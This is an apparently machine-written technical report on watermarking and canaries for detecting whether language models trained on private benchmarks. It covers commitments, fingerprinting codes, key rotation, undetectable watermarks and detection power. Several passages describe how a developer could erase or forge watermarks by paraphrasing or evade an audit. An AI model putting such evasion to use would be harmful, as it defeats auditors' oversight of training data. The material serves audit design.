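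The salt prevents a developer from finding the canary by guessing. A 12-digit canary has a trillion possible values, and a good graphics card can compute about ten billion hashes a second. Without the salt, if the rest of the record were easy to guess, a developer could try every canary in under two minutes. The salt adds 128 random bits that the developer would also have to guess.

The hash also commits the auditor to the original record, because finding a different record and salt that produce the same hash is infeasible. This matters most for watermarks. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 random keys on a model that never trained on the marked text and reports only the lowest p-value. That value will typically be around 0.001. An auditor who has already committed to one key can't substitute any of the other 999.

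An auditor could still publish 1,000 commitments and later open only the one that gave the best result. To rule this out, auditors should number their commitments, announce how many there are and eventually open them all.

The auditor could also search for a favourable key before publishing its hash. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a key that scored high even on clean models built on Qwen3. Public randomness would prevent such a search. The auditor commits to a secret number, waits for the next draw of a national lottery and uses HMAC(secret number, winning numbers) as the watermark key. Since nobody knows the winning numbers in advance, the auditor can't know when committing how the key will score on existing models.

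If all the canaries come from one master key and the auditor commits to that key, opening the commitment reveals every canary. It's better to commit to each canary separately, which a hash tree does with a single published hash. The auditor hashes the 1,024 salted records, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, and publishes it. To open one record while keeping the other 1,023 canaries secret, the auditor reveals the record, its salt and ten other hashes, which are enough to recompute the published hash.

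A commitment doesn't prove that the canary was in the file. An archived copy can show that it was for a public benchmark. For a private one, the auditor can include a hash of the marked file in the record.

### A different mark for each recipient

When an author shares a private benchmark with five companies, using the same mark in every copy can show that the benchmark leaked but not whose copy leaked. Giving each company a copy with its own mark solves this, at least if the companies don't compare their copies.

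#### The Alberta voter list

Elections Alberta, the Canadian province's election agency, used this technique in 2026. It gives copies of the voter list to political parties, and its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that each copy has features that identify its recipient. In April, a separatist group called the Centurion Project had a searchable online database with the names and addresses of close to three million voters.

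According to Global News, the agency's lawyer, Joey Redman, said in court that every copy contains fake names, and that investigators had matched those in the database to a copy given to the Republican Party of Alberta in 2025. *Separatist leader accused of misusing Alberta electors list refuses to co-operate*, a Globe and Mail report reposted on an online forum, gives figures from an affidavit: the agency's technology director had compiled 2,587 fake names, and a search tool found 87 fake entries matching the party's copy. The agency had an injunction against the group three days after learning of the leak.

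The fake names identified the copy but not the person who passed it on. CityNews' *Injunction granted to shutter database of Alberta voter info published by separatists* (2026) quotes Redman as saying a party representative might have provided the list, or somebody might have picked it up from a desk. The Centurion Project said a third party had supplied its data. An auditor who finds one company's mark in another company's model would be in the same position.

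Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) then announced that staff would also check incoming petitions for the fake names from the party's copy. The agency later reported that one petition contained none of them.

This is much weaker evidence than the original match. Suppose the copy has 87 fake names among 2.9 million, and somebody pads a petition with 10,000 names picked at random from the copy. On average, only 0.3 of those names would be fake, so about 74% of the time the check would find no fake names. With 100,000 names, it would still find none about 5% of the time.

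Marks also don't prevent leaks. The agency said in its message that under current law it can't stop a party from passing on its copy. A simpler protection is to leave out the names. In September, Farrell (2026) reported in *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach* that, for now, the copies for parties contain only the number of voters in each area.

#### What recipients learn by comparing copies

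One affidavit raised the possibility that the database combined several lists. Per-recipient marks are most vulnerable when recipients pool their copies in this way, because any difference between the copies may be part of a mark. If every fake name is on only one list, comparing the lists exposes all the fake names.

An auditor can give some recipients the same mark. Suppose one fake name is on the lists of recipients A and B but not C. If A and B compare their lists, they won't notice it. If it then turns up in a leak, the auditor can tell that it came from A's or B's list, not C's. With enough such names in different combinations, the auditor can work out who took part in the leak.

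Fingerprinting codes do this systematically. Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced codes of this kind in the 1990s. They assumed that colluding recipients can change a mark only where their copies differ, because they can't see the rest. In 2003, Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code and proved that no code could improve on it by more than a constant factor. Its length is

*m* = 100 × *c*² × ln(*n*/ε), with the logarithm rounded up

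where *m* is the number of places in the text that can have either of two versions, *n* is the number of recipients, *c* is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, and ε is the allowed probability of accusing anyone innocent.

For ten recipients, three colluders and a 1% risk of a false accusation, the code needs 100 × 3² × 7 = 6,300 places, where 7 is ln(10/0.01) rounded up. ARC-Easy has 112,000 tokens, so it would need a suitable choice between two wordings about every 18 tokens. The code needs 2,800 places to withstand two colluders and 70,000 to withstand all ten. Later versions have cut the factor of 100 to about 10.

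For each place, the auditor draws a secret probability *p* and gives each recipient version 1 with that probability and version 0 otherwise. If the leaked copy has version 1, recipients with version 1 gain √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points each and those with version 0 lose √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points each. With *p* = 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. Sharing a rare version with the leaked copy is thus much more incriminating than sharing a common one.

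An innocent recipient's expected change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, so innocent recipients' totals stay near zero, with a standard deviation of at most √6,300, or about 79. The auditor accuses anyone with more than 420 points. The code is designed to catch at least one of the three colluders, not necessarily all of them, and the probability that all three stay below the threshold is about 0.5% or less.

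These codes assume that the auditor has the leaked copy and can read each place. A model trained on that copy shows only a slight preference for its wording, so the auditor would need a far longer code. It's simpler to give each recipient's copy its own watermark key and test the model with every key, but recipients can still compare their copies and mix them.

### What rotation costs in evidence

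Rotation limits what a developer can learn about any one key, but it also leaves the auditor with less text per key.

Suppose a benchmark has had four releases with 1,000 distinct positions each, and a model trained on them predicts green tokens 54% of the time. If all four releases share a key, the auditor counts 2,160 green tokens among 4,000, 160 more than expected. The standard deviation is 31.6, so z is about 5.1. If each release has its own key, the auditor counts 540 green tokens among 1,000 for each release, and z is about 2.5.

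| Test | Green share | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, 4,000 positions | 54% | 5.1 | about 0.0000002 |
| One of four keys, 1,000 positions | 54% | 2.5 | about 0.006 |
| Four keys pooled, all learned equally well | 54% for each | 5.1 | about 0.0000002 |
| Four keys pooled, only one learned | 54% for one, 50% for the others | 1.3 | about 0.1 |

To pool the keys, the auditor adds the four z values and divides by √4, which gives 5.1 again if the model learned each key equally well. If the model trained on only one release, the pooled value is 1.3, because the other three keys add only noise. In that case, it is better to test each key separately and multiply the smallest p-value by four, which gives about 0.02. But the auditor has to choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

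Rotation is only partly responsible for this. If all four releases shared one key, a model trained on only one of them would still have a z of 1.3 over the 4,000 positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' grid also suggests that using many keys does little harm if the model sees each marked text often enough.

Pooling doesn't help with per-recipient keys, because the auditor wants to know which key the model learned. With 50 recipients, the threshold for each key must be 50 times stricter to keep the overall risk of a false accusation at 5%. This raises the required z-score from about 1.6 to about 3.1, which at a green share of 54% means testing about 1,500 positions instead of about 420. If two recipients mix their copies in equal parts, the green share under each key falls to 52%, and the auditor needs four times as many positions.

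The drawback is less clear for canaries. Based on the CroissantLLM results, ten 100-token traps with 100 copies each would together give slightly stronger evidence than one trap with 1,000 copies. For 50-token traps, the single trap would give stronger evidence. Neither approach would be convincing without more books.

New keys work best with new questions, because a developer can compare two differently marked versions of the same ones, as colluding recipients do.

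### How much context the key should use

The auditor also has to choose how many preceding tokens determine each green list. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) call these tokens the context in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*. A short context makes the green lists easier to learn, and a long one makes the watermark more fragile.

Suppose a rewriting program replaces one token in ten at random. A position keeps its mark only if its own token and all the tokens in its context stay the same.

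| Tokens of context | Positions with the mark intact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 39% |

If one token in ten is changed, a scheme that uses four tokens of context keeps only 59% of its original excess of green tokens, so the auditor needs almost three times as many positions to reach the same z-score. Real paraphrasing changes far more than one token in ten.

Carmona and colleagues assume that an attacker knows how a watermark works and chooses whether to erase it or forge it on other text. Forging matters to auditors because a model trained on forged text would appear to have trained on the benchmark. Every existing watermark they compared was weak against one of the two attacks. SynthID, which uses the last few tokens as context, was hard to forge but lost about two thirds of its signal when a program paraphrased the text. Most of the watermarks that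 survived paraphrasing were easy to forge.

KeyedLex is a compromise that chooses the green list from the grammar of the previous sentence. It assigns that sentence to one of several groups based on its shares of nouns, verbs and other word classes, then uses the group's secret list for the whole next sentence. Replacing a noun with another noun usually leaves the group unchanged. The detector also tries every list, so it can recognise a marked sentence even if the previous one has changed. Even under the attack that suited it best, KeyedLex lost about half of its signal. This was better than the alternatives, but the researchers were testing their own method.

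Carmona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models learned watermarks with short contexts much more readily. That favours short contexts for contamination tests, and rotating the keys makes them safer to use. If each key covers only one small release, even a single-word context may not recur often enough for the developer to learn its green list.

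## Can cryptography hide a mark that training must still pick up?

A developer that collects enough text marked with one key may find a pattern in it, and changing keys only limits how much text it gets per key. Cryptographers have designed watermarks with a stronger guarantee. Without the key, no feasible calculation can tell marked text from unmarked text, however much of it the developer collects. An auditor could then use one key for a whole archive. But the auditor also needs models to pick up the mark during training, which the developer runs without the key.

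### The undetectability game

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) define undetectability as a game. An observer without the key faces two sources of text. The first is an ordinary language model. The second is either the same model again or a version of it that watermarks its answers. The observer can send both sources as many prompts as it likes, and can choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers. It then has to decide whether the second source is marked. Its success is the gap between two probabilities:

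gap = | P(answers "marked" when the source is marked) − P(answers "marked" when it isn't) |

An observer who guesses at random has a gap of 0, and one who is always right has a gap of 1. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient observer has a negligible gap. An observer is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, λ. A gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ.

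An observer can quickly detect the green-list watermark by repeating one prompt until it notices that some words come up too often. Other watermarks are better hidden but still detectable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's looks normal only as long as no two answers share a run of words of a certain length. Another, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, is hidden in any single answer, but Christ and colleagues point out that it leaves noticeable correlations between answers.

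An undetectable watermark can't make the text noticeably worse, because an observer could then detect it by measuring quality. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, adds that nobody can learn the detection key from the outputs. Undetectability is a stronger guarantee than a benchmark's author needs, because a developer that downloads a benchmark has one fixed file and usually can't send prompts to the program that marked it.

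### How the construction works

A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. Christ and colleagues replace most of these with secret numbers that the key holder can compute again later:

1. The program translates tokens into bits. GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, and the model's token probabilities determine the probability of each bit.
2. It writes the opening of the answer with ordinary random numbers and keeps track of how improbable that opening is.
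3. Once the opening is so improbable that no other answer will realistically start the same way, the program uses it as a label for this answer.
4. For each later bit, it feeds the key, the label and the bit's position into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number *u* between 0 and 1.
5. It writes a 1 if *u* is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise a 0.

Suppose the probability of a 1 is 70%. The program writes a 1 when *u* is below 0.7, which happens 70% of the time, so it writes a 1 exactly as often as the unmarked model would. The label keeps the secret numbers from repeating. Without it, an observer who repeated a prompt would get the same answer every time.

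The detector needs the key and the text, but neither the model nor the prompt. It doesn't know where the opening ended, so it tries every possibility. For each one, it recomputes the numbers and gives every later bit a score of ln(1/*u*) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − *u*)) for a 0. In unmarked text, the average score is 1. In marked text, it is

1 + ln 2 × *H*

where *H* is the bit's entropy, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The average is thus 1.69 for a bit that could equally well have been 0 or 1, but only 1.06 for a bit that the model was 99% sure of. In an improved version, the program picks a new label whenever the text has used enough new randomness, so the detector can also recognise a long enough excerpt.

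A benchmark's author could simplify this by using the release and question number as the label, since they know which question is which. The program could then mark a question from its first word.

### Why the text needs randomness

If a prompt has only one acceptable answer, the program can't mark that answer without changing it, and the observer would notice the change. Christ and colleagues measure the room for a mark by the answer's empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would give exactly that answer. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits of empirical entropy.

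They prove that if a watermark often marks answers with at most *t* bits of entropy, an observer can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with *t*. There are at most 2^*t* such answers, so the observer can count how often each one appears. With 10 bits there are at most 1,024 answers to count, but with 128 bits counting is infeasible. A high average entropy isn't enough to prevent detection. A model that almost always gives the same short reply, and occasionally a very long random one, can have a high average even though most of its replies can't carry a mark.

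The detector needs randomness too. Its threshold in the proof is λ standard deviations above the score of unmarked text. If λ is 128 and the model's output has two bits of randomness per token, the text would have to be about 145,000 tokens long, which is more than all of ARC-Easy. With a threshold of ten standard deviations, an auditor would need only about 900 tokens.

Rewriting a test question leaves little freedom in wording, especially in mathematics and code. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of a robust watermark, which covers only outputs containing a long enough stretch with enough hard-to-predict tokens.

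### Why an unlimited computer would still win

An observer with unlimited time could try every possible key on a modest sample of answers from each source. With the correct key, the detector would flag many answers from the marked source and almost none from the other. Christ and colleagues prove that this works against any watermark whose detector rarely flags unmarked text but often flags marked text. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to test them all.

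The guarantee also relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, which nobody has proved.

An auditor can hide a mark even from an observer with unlimited computing power, if the observer sees only a limited amount of text. This requires a much longer key, with a fresh random number for every bit, which is practical for a benchmark released once. ARC-Easy's 112,000 tokens would need about 1.9 million numbers, or 15 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

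Newer research still partly separates provable hiding from practical use. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, present an efficient scheme for practical use and a separate theoretical scheme that is provably undetectable.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The game compares marked and unmarked text from the same model. It doesn't cover later changes to the text, so a developer can still destroy an undetectable mark by rewriting everything. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that no watermark can resist every attempt at removal, even if the detector is also given the prompt. The proof relies on what Christ and colleagues call a strong assumption about the attacker's ability to rephrase text.

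They have their own theorem showing that users who can make a watermarked chatbot continue any text they choose can remove its watermark. At 2023 prices, doing so would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token GPT-4 answer from $0.48 to about $960. The theorem matters less for benchmarks because the developer can't query the auditor's marking program, but the developer can use its own model to rewrite the finished text.

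Anyone who steals the key can run the detector on every text the auditor has marked with it. A stronger cryptographic proof wouldn't help, because all these proofs assume the key is secret.

The game also excludes testing. The observer can't see the auditor's queries to a suspect model or query the detector. The developer may be able to do both, and the proof doesn't limit what the developer learns that way.

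The proof also doesn't cover what the developer knows from outside the text. If Llama rewrote a benchmark, the developer may recognise Llama's style or already have the original questions. It may also know who published the file and when. It could then discard or rewrite everything from that source without finding a mark.

### Do hiding and learning contradict each other?

A mark that is both undetectable and learnable may seem impossible, because training is an efficient procedure that doesn't use the key, so if a model absorbs the mark, an efficient procedure has found it.

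But a procedure can reproduce a mark without finding it. A photocopier copies watermarked text, and the key holder can still detect the watermark in the copy. Training could likewise leave a trace in the weights that only the key reveals. To win the game, the observer has to know whether the text was marked, and having a model with such a trace doesn't give it the answer.

A simple mark can be hidden and still be picked up in training. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 places where either of two words fits equally well. The author tosses a coin for each place and keeps the list of results secret. Even a computer with unlimited power couldn't distinguish the published text from one whose author had picked the words at random without intending a mark. But a model that trains on the benchmark becomes slightly more likely to predict the published words. If it prefers them in 540 of the 1,000 places,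 the z-score is about 2.5, and a model that had never seen the text would do this well less than 1% of the time.

This test works because the auditor runs the published text through the model and checks whether the model has memorised particular words. The auditor couldn't find the mark in new text the model writes, because the tosses follow no rule and memorising 1,000 of them doesn't help the model predict the next one.

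The argument that training can't pick up an undetectable mark is much stronger for marks that follow a rule. Suppose training taught a model a general rule that helped it predict marked text it hadn't seen. The observer could then train a model on half of the marked text and check whether it predicts the other half better than the unmarked source's own probabilities do. If it does, the observer has told marked text from unmarked text, so the mark is detectable. This argument is informal, not a published theorem, but it suggests that a model can pick up an undetectable mark only by memorising pieces of the text.

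The word-pair watermark by Huang and colleagues is a general rule in this sense, because models use the pairs in new questions. A developer with enough comparable text could therefore find them in principle, but it would have to pick out 250 pairs from about 100,000 possible pairs.

Green-list watermarks fall somewhere in between. Their trace is tied to windows from the training data, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes, but short windows also turn up in new text. The construction by Christ and colleagues uses the whole opening of a text instead of a short window, and that opening should never occur again. An auditor would therefore almost certainly need reading mode to find a trace of this watermark.

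Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a rewriting model with an undetectable watermark may, in theory, be the best way to mark a dataset. But in July 2026 they called it an open question whether the learnability that auditors need is in fundamental tension with indistinguishability. The coin tosses show only that one kind of mark can have both properties, not how often a large model would have to see a cryptographic watermark before an auditor could detect it.

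### Which watermarks have models learned?

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, ran some of the first experiments on whether a model learns a watermark from its training text. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on them. The fine-tuned copy wrote 200-token continuations of 5,000 excerpts of news-like text without any watermarking program, and the researchers checked each continuation for the watermark.

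The table shows their results for Aaronson's watermark with different lengths of context.

| Tokens of context | Repeated three-token sequences in the marked text | Median p-value, marked text | Median p-value, student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 | 14% | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| 4 | 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

With the key, all three versions of the mark were very easy to detect in the original text. But the student learned only the versions with shorter contexts well, and these were also the easiest to notice without the key. In ordinary text from the model, only 3% of three-token sequences were repeats.

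The watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues fits this pattern less well. Its text was no more repetitive than ordinary text, yet the median p-value for students trained on it was 0.0001, the lowest the test could give. However, all of the passages used the same sequence of 256 sets of secret numbers, and the students probably learned this regularity. An observer with many passages could look for it too.

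The green-list mark was also harder to learn when it depended on more context. With δ = 2, the student's median p-value was about one in a million for one token of context but 0.1 for two. Gu and colleagues then gave the two-token version five times as much training, using a method in which the student copies the teacher's watermarked probabilities for every possible next token. The median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012, so the student could learn even this weak mark, but slowly. A developer that scrapes marked text doesn't get those probabilities, so its models would probably learn the mark even more slowly.

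Further fine-tuning on ordinary web text removed the learned watermarks from the student models' writing. Developers often train a model in several stages, so this is a problem for an auditor who can see only what the model writes.

These results are from 2023 and come from short samples of free writing. Newer tests that look for the trace in a model's predictions are more sensitive. For *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues trained student models on a teacher model's step-by-step reasoning under three watermarks: Aaronson's, Google's SynthID and their own. All three used three tokens of context, and the researchers detected each one in the students with p-values far below the usual threshold. The watermarks made no significant difference to how much the students improved at school mathematics.

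None of these watermarks meets the cryptographic definition of undetectability, because they all reuse secret numbers in some way. The experiments therefore don't measure how well models would learn a watermark that does.

### How much exposure can a test detect?

A developer may have trained on only some of a benchmark's questions. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculate how this limits an audit. Three quantities matter:

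- α, the fraction of the questions that the model trained on
- ρ, which measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions
- *m*, the number of questions that the auditor tests

Detection depends on the product αρ√*m*. If it is close to zero, even the best possible test flags a contaminated model hardly more often than a clean one. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 questions (*m*), the model trained on 1% of them (α), and ρ is 0.5. According to the paper's bound, no test with a 5% false-positive rate has more than a 13% chance of detecting the contamination.

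The auditor rarely knows ρ, but may be able to estimate how well a particular test score works. Shihab and colleagues define its efficacy, *e*, as the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. It can't be larger than ρ. If the model trained on a fraction α of the questions, the average score shifts by α*e* standard deviations, and averaging over *m* questions reduces the random noise to 1/√*m*. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-positive rate, the smallest detectable fraction is therefore about

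α = 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

Here 2.486 is again the sum of 1.645 for the false-positive rate and 0.842 for the power. With 1,000 questions and an efficacy of 0.5, the result is 2.486/(0.5 × 31.6) = 0.157, or about 16%. If a model had trained on 100 of the 1,000 questions, the test would probably miss it.

| Questions tested | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | not detectable | 50% | 25% |
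| 1,000 | 79% | 16% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 5% | 2.5% |

The formula assumes the auditor knows the exact average score of unseen questions. If the auditor has to estimate it from 250 questions that the model certainly hasn't seen, testing 1,000 suspect questions is only as good as testing 200. The smallest detectable fraction then rises from 16% to 35%.

How well this works depends on what the model saw in training. Shihab and colleagues trained a very small model (160 million parameters) on four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions and compared it with a model that hadn't seen them. Exact copies shifted the score by about 1 standard deviation, paraphrases by 0.7 and copies with shuffled words by 0.44. When the model saw only the answers, the shift was indistinguishable from zero.

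#### Where the formula failed

Shihab and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to calculate how many texts an auditor needs to test. They continued training small models on half of a collection of texts, so they knew which ones each model had seen, and ran audits of the recommended size. The formula predicted an 80% chance of detection, but in all nine setups that passed their checks, the actual chance was lower, from 1% to 74%. The recommended size was typically only about 60% of what the test needed.

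This is probably because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for small samples. In one round of experiments, it gave sample sizes of only 8 to 42 texts. The exact test they used was also somewhat conservative, and they didn't establish how much each factor contributed. The approximation should work better for 1,000 questions, but the 16% figure is still a rough and possibly optimistic estimate.

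Simulating the whole test on texts known to be seen or unseen by the model gave better results. In eight setups, the sample sizes chosen this way gave a 79% to 92% chance of detection. In the ninth, the simulation yielded no recommended sample size, whereas the formula had yielded 22 texts, with which the test detected almost nothing. But an outside auditor usually can't run this simulation for a closed model, because it requires texts that the model is known to have trained on.

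The limit matters for faint marks, where a trained model's behaviour overlaps heavily with a clean one's. It doesn't apply to evidence that an unexposed model would almost never produce. If a model recites a secret 12-digit canary, for example, one question is enough, provided the canary hasn't leaked elsewhere.

### What a negative result means for a faint mark

In the coin-toss benchmark, a trained model preferred the published word 54% of the time instead of 50%. The standard deviation of a single toss is 0.5, so the efficacy is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. If the model trained on the whole benchmark, a test on all 1,000 places has about an 81% chance of detecting it. If it trained on only half, the chance falls to about 35%.

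Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on the benchmark, and the test finds nothing. If training would have covered the whole benchmark, that chance falls to about 17%. If training would have covered only half of it, the chance falls to about 41%, so the auditor has learned very little.

The test may also find nothing because the developer rewrote the text or trained on it only once. Shihab and colleagues conclude that a negative result can be interpreted only if the auditor also reports how sensitive the test was. An auditor can estimate this before releasing a benchmark by training a small open model on the marked text and measuring how many passes over the text are needed before the test detects the mark. The estimate may not hold for a much larger commercial model, but it would show whether the mark is too faint to detect even under favourable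 conditions.
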